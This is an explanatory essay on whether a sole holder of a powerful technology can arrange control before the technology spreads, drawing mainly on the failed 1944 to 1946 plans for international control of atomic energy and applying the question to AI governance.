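# Whether a temporary monopoly over a powerful technology makes control possible that is lost once the technology spreads

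## What is the claim, and why might the number of holders matter?

The first state or firm to master a powerful technology has it alone for a while. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Such a period is a monopoly, or exclusive lead, in which only one state, firm or close alliance can make or use the technology. The holder is the leader, and a rival still trying to acquire the technology is a laggard. The monopoly ends with proliferation, or spread, when other states, firms or individuals acquire the technology.

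People have long asked what the leader in a powerful technology could do for everyone's safety while its lead lasts. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the question from 1944, when scientists and officials began to ask whether anyone could keep atomic energy out of an arms race and still share its benefits. The question has come up again with artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies train the frontier models, the most capable of the day.

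Much of the evidence concerns the atomic bomb, which needs fissile material. The atoms of fissile material split when slow neutrons hit them and release enough new neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. In practice, the material is uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and both are hard to get. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically, so a plant has to separate the two by a mass difference of about one percent, repeating the step many times. Plutonium barely occurs in nature. A reactor has to make it from uranium-238, and workers then have to extract it by remote control from intensely radioactive fuel. In 1946 the United States was separating uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and making plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Any other country that wanted a bomb needed similar plants.

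### The claim in three parts

In its strongest form, the claim is that restraint is easiest to arrange while one party holds a technology alone, and that the chance is lost once several rivals have it, however much goodwill they later show. During the monopoly, no other supplier can undercut the holder's restrictions, no rival has a hidden stock, and the holder has something that every laggard wants. On this view, a leader that cares about control must act before the others catch up.

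People close to the American bomb made a similar argument at the time. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wanted a workable plan before the arms race "attains such momentum that it cannot be stopped". They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* after two of the officials involved, on the assumption that the monopoly would end. Estimates varied, but most informed people expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years.

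The argument bundles together three statements that can be true or false separately:

- Exclusivity creates options that a leader would not otherwise have.
- Leaders use those options.
- Spread ends them.

Whether exclusivity creates options is a question about capability. Exclusivity creates an option only if a sole holder could do something that two rivals could not do just as well.

Whether leaders use their options depends on their motives and domestic politics, and theory gives some reason to doubt that they will. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, apply John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people choose fair rules when they don't know which position they will end up in. A state or firm that cannot tell whether it will win a race has reason to want limits on the race and protection for the losers. As it grows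 confident of winning, it may want less governance, or governance that mainly restricts who else may join. If so, the party with the most options could be the least inclined to use those that restrict its own actions.

Another part of the claim is that the technology's spread ends the options for control. This loss, called foreclosure, comes in degrees, since an option may disappear or only become harder to carry out. Historians and political scientists disagree about whether spread removes options or creates them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of the scholars it covers treat 1944 to 1951 as a brief opening in which proposals that would normally look naive got a serious hearing. Others argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after both superpowers could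 destroy each other, long after the monopoly ended.

### What a sole holder can do

The simplest option is to withhold the technology, which needs nobody's consent. The leader can keep its methods secret, or it can restrict the materials, machines or knowledge that others would need, which is called supply-side control. Supply-side control works best at a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers can provide and that others cannot soon replace. Scientists, as well as governments, can withhold a technology. Emery‑Xu and colleagues recall that in 1940, before anyone had an atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard talked his colleague Louis Turner out of publishing an idea for a plutonium bomb.

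A leader can also give others access on certain conditions, and first movers sometimes set standards for everybody this way. The United States bars airlines that fall short of its safety rules from flying to American airports, which influences safety standards worldwide. This leverage does not strictly require a monopoly, since control over access to a market that others are unwilling to lose is enough. But a laggard with a second supplier can look for easier terms.

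The leader can instead offer to give up some or all of its advantage if the laggards promise not to build the technology themselves. Such a deal needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others keep their word. Verification creates a transparency-security trade-off, because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also show a rival where to strike or what to copy.

Striking a bargain also shrinks the lead that the holder is bargaining with. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard and colleagues accepted that any plan for international control would speed up the end of the American monopoly, but they thought the United States could manage the risk by proceeding in stages. Some theoretical information had to be released at the start because the United Nations commission could not begin its work without it, but the details of bomb construction could wait until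 the last stage. At least some of the plants would still be on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would be well placed to resume if the plan broke down.

A more ambitious course is to found an institution and hand the technology over to it. In the 1940s, "international control" meant placing atomic energy under binding international rules or a common authority. Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority. Once it was fully running, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, fissile stocks or the plants that make them. The proposal led to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which Los Alamos National Laboratory describes as the first formal American proposal for international control. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think the idea is worth reconsidering for AI. They argue that a single international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a treaty among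 many developers, though states might lose some sovereignty.

The last option is coercion. The Franck Report, written in 1945 by scientists on the wartime bomb project, described nuclear power as "a means of political pressure in peace". A leader can threaten a laggard or even launch a preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Emery‑Xu and colleagues list a milder-sounding version, in which the leader locks in a temporary advantage and becomes a de facto hegemon. They say the United States might have done this while it alone had the bomb, and they regard it as perhaps the most ethically troubling route. Coercion restrains the rival but not the leader, so it is debatable whether it counts as governance.

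A leader cannot pursue all of these at once. Strict secrecy undermines a bargain, because the other side cannot judge proposals about a technology it does not understand. Threats do not help to found a common authority.

### How spread could close the options

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says the American atomic monopoly rests on both knowledge and physical facilities. A government can shut a plant, transfer it or build a matching one abroad on a timetable, but it cannot take back knowledge that other countries have learned. Even theoretical knowledge helps a rival skip dead ends and work on several steps at the same time.

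Dean Acheson and his committee, in their letter introducing the text by Barnard and colleagues, guessed that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped nation up to one year out of five. The rival would still have to build the plants. So a leak of knowledge need not end a monopoly that rests on heavy industry, but it matters more when a technology depends less on rare equipment. It matters much more for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can copy, run and alter it. The hardware is easier to restrict, because compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips.

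Unrecorded stocks build up as well. Inspectors can watch a reactor and confirm that it has stopped making plutonium, but to show that a state has none hidden away, they need to know how much it made before they arrived. The initial count of weapons, material or chips is the baseline for every later inspection. Each new producer adds a production history that inspectors must reconstruct, largely from the producer's own records. The problem can also grow before the technology spreads, because a sole holder that keeps producing for ten years makes its own baseline less certain.

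Once a technology is in use, restricting it takes away something people already rely on. Generals write war plans around a weapon, and companies build products on a model.

Finally, more parties must agree. A simple example shows how quickly this bites. The probabilities in it are invented, and it assumes independence: each holder complies or cheats without regard to what the others do. With *n* holders there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a relationship in which one side may suspect the other. Two holders form one pair. Nine holders form 36. Now suppose each holder complies with an agreement with probability 0.95. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each holder:

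| Holders | Pairs | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.95² ≈ 0.90 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63 |

For the probability that all nine holders comply to return to 0.90, each holder's risk of cheating would have to fall from 5 percent to roughly 1 percent.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that holders act independently. Real holders watch one another, and one party's cheating may lead the rest to cheat. In the extreme case where they all comply or all cheat together, the chance of full compliance is 0.95 however many there are. The calculation also counts a single breach as total failure, which is reasonable if one cheat could gain a decisive advantage but much too harsh if a small violation would change little. Emery‑Xu and colleagues make the general point cautiously, writing that governing fewer actors is "often simpler".

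The problem of control also changes in kind as the number of holders grows. With a sole holder, control depends on what that holder chooses to do and whether the laggards will accept it. Two rivals each have something to give up, and each can punish the other for cheating. In a small group, some members may leave restraint to the others, but they may all share an interest in keeping everyone else out. Once the technology is generally available, no one can identify every party to invite to a negotiation, and any control has to work on inputs or uses. We can therefore learn rather little from a treaty between two superpowers about how to control a technology that anyone can download.

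The number of holders also depends on what "holding" means. The American nuclear monopoly was partly shared, since Britain and Canada had some of the raw materials, the theory and part of the know-how. In AI, training a model takes vastly more computing power than running it, so far more actors can use a system than could build one.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known argument about timing comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His starting point, quoted in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), is that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it to avoid them. These two conditions tend not to hold at the same time. In a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018),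 he wrote that "during its early stages, when it can be controlled, not enough can be known" about the harm to justify controlling it, and that by the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. Decades later the damage was clear, but by then changing the car meant changing many other things that had grown up around it. He called this entrenchment. He also blamed competition between firms or nations, which, as Genus and Stirling explain, narrows attention to improving the path everyone is already on.

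Croy objects that few technologies are at either extreme. Prediction improves gradually, and people in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of the petrol car. There may be a middle period when people know enough to act and the technology is still flexible enough to change. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are quick and cheap to correct. Croy replies that this flexibility costs money, and that without some ability to predict, nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for.

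Writers on AI governance often cite the dilemma in support of acting early, but they tend to change its second half. Emery‑Xu and colleagues restate it as a warning that if regulation comes late, the technology will be "already in the hands of actors less willing and able to be regulated". That concerns spread, whereas Collingridge was writing about entrenchment, and either can occur without the other. A single state's armed forces may come to rely on a weapon that no rival has, and several laboratories may be able to make something that nobody yet depends on. If control is lost through entrenchment, a longer monopoly will not preserve it.

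The first half of the dilemma also makes control harder for the leader, which is likely to know least about the harm while it is the only holder. The atomic bomb was unusual because its harm was recognised early. By November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had publicly called it a means of destruction "hitherto unknown" and declared that there was no adequate military defence against it.

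## Why did the American atomic monopoly not lead to international control?

People who knew about the bomb began proposing ways to control it a year before the first test. Between July 1944 and June 1946, at least seven plans reached the American government or the United Nations, but none came into force. The negotiations had failed by the end of 1946, more than two and a half years before the monopoly ended, so the spread of the bomb cannot have caused their failure. Knowing what each plan required of the United States and the Soviet Union helps explain why the negotiations failed.

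### The early proposals

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the bomb project and to begin talks on international control. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a complete exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". Zaidi and Dafoe note that he did not explain how anyone would check compliance, what would happen to the existing plants or in what order the steps would come. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt was friendlier in person, and Bohr left believing he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

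In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office, and his colleague James Conant sent a memorandum to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They estimated that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme. They wanted to share the science with all countries, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections.

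The Soviet test came almost five years after Bush and Conant's memorandum, close to their forecast. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years. The project's secrecy rules kept Bush and Conant from arguing the point openly, and by early 1946 President Truman believed Groves. Because the government expected a long monopoly, it had little reason to bargain it away early.

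Stimson changed his mind about what to ask of the Soviets. In December 1944 he wanted a "real quid pro quo" for atomic information, such as more liberal rule inside the Soviet Union. By September 1945 he had dropped that demand and proposed a simple covenant in which the Soviets would not build a bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. The proposal included no inspections or penalties. When he presented it to the Cabinet shortly before he retired, some of his colleagues thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

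Bush was the first to suggest introducing international control in stages. In his plan of November 1945, a United Nations agency would begin by spreading scientific information and giving scientists access to one another's basic research. The UN would then set up inspections, while countries gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants and, towards the end, the most secret industrial know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after that. Every later American plan also dealt with the bombs late in the process.

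James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, adopted a modified version in December after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. His officials loosened the sequence so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. At a conference in Moscow that month, Byrnes left out key passages about the stages, which upset Truman, and he had to restore them. Stalin agreed at the conference to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946.

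### Ownership instead of inspection

The commission would need an American proposal, so Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to do the preliminary work. The committee's consultants, Barnard and colleagues, produced the most detailed plan of the period. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, drafted most of it.

The consultants set out to design an inspection system but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would not work. Most of the steps in producing nuclear power are also steps in making a bomb. If states could run their own reactors and promise not to misuse the plutonium, inspectors would have to work out what each state intended to do with it.

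Inspection also posed large practical difficulties. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that guarding a single uranium separation plant would take 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Good engineers would not want the job. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the technology, and its inspectors could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle they did not know. Any country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

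The consultants proposed that only an international Atomic Development Authority be allowed to do the dangerous work. Only the Authority could mine uranium, so a uranium mine run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called this a "red light". Inspectors would only have to find out whether the mine existed. The same reasoning applied to reactors that made plutonium. The consultants thought a secret programme would need so many large and unusual installations between the mine and the bomb that other countries were bound to notice.

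The Authority would therefore own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but it can yield bomb material once someone has enough uranium to start the process. The Authority would also own the refineries, stockpiles, separation plants and large reactors, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because the consultants wanted it to learn of new dangers before any government did. States and companies could, under licence, run small research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and eventually generate power.

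As long as all the Authority's plants stood in the United States, other countries could rely only on American good intentions. Barnard and colleagues did not believe that UN guards could hold a plant against the host country's army, so they proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations. If one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones within reach and would not be at a disadvantage.

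To remove the danger of national bomb programmes, the Authority would have built facilities in several countries, presumably including the Soviet Union, that could make bomb material. If the arrangement had collapsed, several governments would have been closer to a bomb than they were in 1946. The consultants accepted this risk because they thought that if a government seized the facilities, the others would notice and have time to respond.

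The plan also relied on a technical hope that turned out to be wrong. The consultants believed that the Authority could "denature" uranium-235 and plutonium by adding another isotope of the same element. The mixture would still run a reactor but would not explode by any method then known. Chemists could not remove the added isotope, and separating it by other means would take a complicated plant and a lot of skill. The consultants guessed that a state that seized the fuel of one power reactor would need two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons. They admitted that later discoveries might change this.

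Groves and other scientists doubted denaturing as soon as the plan became public. According to a State Department notice about *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Groves called together leading scientists from the bomb project in April 1946 to review how much safety denaturing provided. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the planners risked relying on a speculative fix that has not since proved effective.

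The error was serious because Barnard and colleagues expected about half of all atomic power to come from reactors that states or companies could run with little supervision. Those reactors would be safe only because they burned denatured fuel. Without such fuel, the Authority would have had to own nearly the whole industry or go back to the close inspection that Barnard's group had already rejected.

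### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present a plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and rewrote it. In his speech to the new commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb". He kept the idea of an international authority but made three important changes.

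The best-known parts of Baruch's plan concerned punishment and the veto. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish, in atomic matters, the veto that lets each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block a decision. The United States and its allies dominated the Council, so without the veto Soviet leaders could expect to be outvoted.

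Several Americans, including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought the argument over the veto was a waste of effort. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, up to declaring war, and no Security Council vote would stop them. He was surely right that a veto could not protect a great power from a war its rivals were determined to fight. But Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that he had little room to drop the demand.

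Baruch also left mining and refining to private industry. The authority would own only activities that were potentially dangerous to world security, and would license or inspect the rest. This pleased business but undermined the reasoning behind the original scheme. Barnard and colleagues had wanted the authority to own the mines so that the existence of any other mine would be a warning. If private mines are legal, inspectors have to track where the ore goes, a task the consultants had given up on.

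Baruch also changed the order of stages. Barnard and colleagues had distinguished between steps that had to come in a certain order for the plan to work and steps that governments could schedule as they liked. Control of raw materials had to come early. The date when the United States would stop making bombs was negotiable, because it affected whether other countries would accept the plan but not whether it would work. Baruch left much less room for negotiation. He insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, and the United States would give up its bombs last.

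Wallace compared the effect to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got, or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. It was asking the Soviets to show both their cards immediately, after which the Americans would decide "whether we want to continue to play the game".

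The Soviet and American concessions differed in kind. The Soviets would have disclosed the location of their mines, which they could not take back, while the Americans would have promised to hand over their bombs several years later. If the process had stopped halfway, the Soviets would have permanently lost the secrecy of their mines, while the Americans would still have had their bombs and lost very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

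Baruch's plan may not fully explain why international control failed. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the Soviets as cautiously interested in the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal plan and immediately hostile to Baruch's. But under the earlier plan too, the United States would have given up its bombs only at a late stage, and the plan set no date by which the Americans had to stop making more.

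### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a plan that reversed Baruch's order, putting disarmament before controls. States would agree never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violations would be a "crime against humanity", but each country would set the penalties in its own law. The Security Council would keep its veto and oversee two committees, one to exchange atomic information and the other to see that countries kept the agreement.

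| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | An international authority owns or leases them | Private firms run them under licence or inspection | No international control |
| American bombs | Go at a late stage, with the date left open | Go last, after a survey of Soviet resources | Go within three months |
| Response to cheating | Early warning gives other states time to act | Swift punishment, with no veto | National penalties, with the veto kept |

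The Americans could not accept the Soviet plan, because they would have given up their only advantage before anyone had shown that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. The Soviet Union was in fact building one in secret. Historians think that Soviet leaders did not expect the Americans to accept the plan and put it forward for propaganda, and perhaps to learn something about the American programme from the discussion.

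The talks went on for six months with neither side changing its position much. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States should be free to keep making bombs through most of the transition. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York in October, but then attacked the plan and Baruch personally before the General Assembly.

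In December 1946, ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Council had only eleven members. The twelve votes fit the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which consisted of those eleven countries and Canada. The majority meant little in practice because the commission reported to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, so both sides understood the abstention as a refusal.

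### Why the talks failed

Stalin's aims alone may have been enough to prevent international control. After August 1945 he was determined to have a bomb, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race, since he expected either to catch up or to make do with larger conventional forces. Gromyko said forty years later that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

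A memory that old, from a man defending a long career, would not settle the matter alone. But it agrees with the Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, which show Stalin and Molotov following the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible, or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American one, so conclusions about Stalin are less certain than those about Truman.

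Inspection was a problem for Soviet leaders whatever order the stages came in. If foreigners mapped the mines and plants, their maps could serve as a list of targets, at a time when some Americans were openly calling for preventive war. The foreigners' presence might also weaken the regime's hold on its own population. Soviet officials also did not believe that the proposed authority would be truly international. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised their delegation, expected it to be "in reality, probably… American". Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

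American leaders also worried about transparency, because serious negotiations could have revealed to Stalin how few bombs the United States had. It had around seven at the end of 1946. The number was so secret that the President did not clearly know it, and when he found out in 1947 he was visibly shocked at how low it was.

American support for control was also weaker than the official plan suggests. The army had shrunk quickly after the war and could not have defended Europe against a Soviet invasion. Many officials therefore thought the bomb made up for the army's weakness, and others thought it gave them diplomatic leverage. Most were confident of staying ahead in any arms race for at least the next decade. Baruch and his team considered their plan the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no agreement to a worse one. By mid-1946 the administration had stopped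 expecting a deal and was negotiating mainly so that the Soviets would be blamed for the failure.

In surveys of September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, even though 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. Public opinion therefore gave politicians no reason to make concessions for international control. Then, in February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in North America, and support for cooperation fell.

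A fairer order of stages would have helped only if both governments wanted an agreement, and there is not much evidence that either did by the summer of 1946. Their dispute over the order was partly a result of this. Each proposed that the other take the first big risk, and neither seems to have looked hard for a compromise, though the order of stages looks like the easiest obstacle to fix. Negotiators could have matched each Soviet disclosure with an American concession, such as a halt in bomb production.

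### Was there a chance in 1944 or 1945?

Those who think the United States missed a chance usually place it earlier. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but that Americans should still ask why they had failed in something so important to them. Summerscales recounts that Oppenheimer criticised his government for relying on UN forums with no real diplomatic power when it could have approached the top Soviet leaders directly. Oppenheimer also thought the government had contradicted itself by advocating openness while guarding its secrets.

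There is some reason to think an earlier approach might have had a better chance. In 1944 the United States and the Soviet Union were still fighting on the same side. Stalin fully committed to building a bomb only after Hiroshima, and much of the American hostility toward the Soviet Union also developed after that. The spy scandal, the quarrel over Soviet troops in Iran and George Kennan's "Long Telegram", which argued that the Soviet Union was inherently expansionist, all came in early 1946, too late to have affected an offer made in 1944. Secrecy had also prevented serious planning, because hardly anyone with the relevant political experience knew about the bomb project.

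It is difficult to say what an earlier offer to Stalin would have contained. Bohr's proposal included no mechanism for control, and Stimson's proposed covenant of 1945 had no safeguards. Soviet spies had already been inside the Manhattan Project, so telling Stalin about it would have conceded little. Byrnes approached the Soviets fairly directly in Moscow in December 1945, but this produced only an agreement to set up a commission. Stalin probably also objected to foreign inspectors before 1946.

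Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one or two would not have changed the result. They think better policymaking would probably not have been enough, and they list much larger changes that might have been. Stalin could have died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors. The Soviet Union could have accepted a junior position in the world, or the two countries could have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia. Policymakers could have been far more worried about an arms race. The two sides could have been equally strong, or the United States could have stopped the Soviet programme by force.

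Their judgement is convincing for the negotiations of 1946 but less secure for 1944, because much of the evidence comes from later. An early approach could plausibly have removed one source of mistrust at most, and nobody has shown that this would have changed what Stalin wanted. There may have been a small chance of international control, but the people who regret missing it tend to overlook how little Bohr and Stimson had worked out.

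Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that the episode is in some ways a single observation. One large shock could have changed the outcome, so they advise readers to study how people made decisions and put less weight on the result. This limits what either side can claim about monopolies. If Stalin would have refused any plan, the failure is very little evidence about whether a different leader could trade a different technology for an agreement with a different rival.

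### The monopoly as an offer and as an obstacle

The monopoly clearly helped make the American offer possible. Only a country that held every atomic bomb could offer to put them all under international control. In 1946 there were very few bombs, all in the United States, so nobody had to worry that another state was hiding a stockpile. Uranium also seemed scarce enough for one authority to own all of it. That looked much less realistic by the 1950s, when prospectors had found more. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the period as a rare moment when influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly.

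The American monopoly also made the offer of international control hard to accept. When only one side has the weapon, any transition leaves someone exposed. If the stronger side gives up its bombs last, the weaker side has to open its territory to inspection while its rival is still armed. If the stronger side gives them up first, it disarms without knowing what the other is building. Even after a complete handover, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, and Soviet scientists might not have. Stalin could remove that difference only by finishing his own programme, which the agreement would have forbidden.

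It was hard for the American plans to reassure the Soviet Union, because they also had to satisfy Americans. Barnard and colleagues told their readers that early disclosures would not essentially alter American superiority. That could comfort a senator, but it gave a Soviet official good reason to conclude that his country would be the weaker party for years, with foreign inspectors on its soil.

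Zaidi and Dafoe include equal strength among the conditions that might have led to international control. Two equal powers could have made matching concessions and more easily recognised a fair bargain. If that is right, the monopoly helped the United States make a proposal but did not help get it accepted. Waiting for the Soviet Union to catch up might have weakened the United States' position to propose control while improving the chance of agreement.

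The American monopoly explains only part of the Soviet refusal in 1946. Summerscales notes that Stalin's successors kept resisting intrusive Western inspections on Soviet territory for decades, even though they had their own bombs by then. The deadlock over inspection eased only as satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling let each side watch the other from outside.

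## Could the atomic monopoly have been prolonged by secrecy, ore purchases or force?

During the talks on international control, the United States also tried to prolong its monopoly by buying up uranium and keeping secrets, and some Americans wanted to use force. None of this prevented the Soviet test of August 1949, but a more determined effort might have made the monopoly last longer.

### Buying up the world's uranium

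General Groves wanted to control the world's uranium, both to supply his own bomb project and to keep the ore from other countries, especially the Soviet Union. The Nuclear Museum describes the secret Murray Hill Area Project, whose staff read tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages, to locate the ore. In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy it, with Groves as chairman. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, he paid $37.5 million into an account that was not subject to the usual audits, and in 1944 the Trust bought about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide from the Belgian Congo.

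Congolese ore was unusually rich, so a plant had less rock to treat for each tonne of uranium. Colorado's ore was poor and expensive to process. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Grand Junction, CO* reports that Colorado supplied 14 percent of the Manhattan Project's uranium and that the rest came mainly from the Congo and Canada. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore, and that its engineers could not achieve the "revolution in extraction techniques" needed to exploit it quickly.

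In December 1945 Groves described the uranium supply in a secret letter to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, later published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945). The Trust's group of countries controlled 97 percent of the uranium then being produced. But it had only 35 percent of the large low-grade deposits that a country might develop over ten years or more if it ignored the cost. The Soviet Union and Argentina had the other 65 percent. Groves thought the Soviets could probably not use their ore unless they "completely disregarded" the costs of production.

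Stalin was willing to spend heavily on the bomb. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one. The Soviet Union could afford this even after the war, since its annual output in 1946 was roughly fourteen times the total cost of the Manhattan Project.

Controlling most of the market was also a weak defence against a rival that needed only a modest amount of ore. Groves put the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project at 100 tons of uranium and thorium, less than a tenth of what the Trust bought from the Congo in 1944. Soviet scientists searching defeated Germany in 1945 found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, and the Soviet Union then opened or took over mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Trust could not compete for ore in countries that the Red Army occupied. Groves told Patterson that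 there was no possibility of controlling all of the world's supply.

The purchases may still have delayed the Soviets. According to *Physics Today*, they had found no promising deposits by June 1941 and entered the Cold War well behind the Americans in finding and extracting uranium. But control of rich ore could hold back a rival only until it learned to use poor ore. By December 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission had also worked out how to exploit Colorado's low-grade ores and no longer worried about supplies, as the New Zealand Press Association reported in *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects*.

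### What secrecy could protect

Many Americans believed there was a single "atomic secret" that would let the Soviets build a bomb once they had it. Scientists kept explaining, without much success, that the basic physics was already public and that the hard parts were industrial skill and money. Groves and other opponents of international control found the idea of a secret useful and kept repeating it.

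Yet Groves supported the most helpful official disclosure of the period. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves wanted to justify the money he had spent and make clear what people could discuss in public. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets, but their secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

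The report showed which methods had worked and, by leaving others out, which probably had not. Its first edition also mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" of the Hanford reactors, in which a by-product of fission could absorb enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction. Groves cut the passage from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions, and the deletion drew their attention to the problem.

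Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets much more detailed information, including a description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Estimates of the time the spying saved are usually one or two years. If that is right, perfect secrecy might have prolonged the monopoly until about 1951.

Even with this help, the Soviets needed about as long as the Americans had. The Manhattan Project began in October 1941 and tested a bomb in July 1945, a little under four years later. The Soviet Union accelerated its work after Hiroshima and tested a bomb four years later. In 1946, its engineers had Fuchs's information and the Smyth Report but were still struggling to build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. The war had also devastated their country, so the information may still have saved them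 time. But the comparison suggests that building the plants took up most of the time, and American secrecy could do little to slow that construction.

### Shutting out Britain

The United States also kept atomic secrets from Britain, its closest partner. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war to cooperate on atomic development. The agreement was so secret that most American policymakers did not know of it, and Truman ignored it when he found out. In August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred officials from giving other countries, including Britain, information about making bombs or the material for them.

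In December 1945, eight months before the Act, Clement Attlee's government decided to build a reactor to make plutonium. That timing doesn't fit well with the claim, sometimes made, that the exclusion led Britain to build its own bomb. A small group of ministers formally approved work on a bomb in January 1947, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The Act probably strengthened the case for going ahead, because ministers could no longer count on American help. It must also have slowed the work, since British scientists had to rediscover things their American colleagues could have told them.

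More cooperation might have kept Britain from building a separate arsenal if the Americans had offered a share of theirs in return. The two governments discussed such an arrangement in 1949, but Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended the talks. Without such an offer, the Act may have both delayed a British bomb and made it more certain. In any case, the Soviet Union had already ended the monopoly by the time Britain had a bomb.

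### Why the forecasts were wrong

American officials disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant | September 1944 | A lead of three or four years |
| Leslie Groves | From 1945 | About twenty years |
| Planners of Pincher, the first plan for war with the Soviet Union | 1946 | Monopoly until 1956 |
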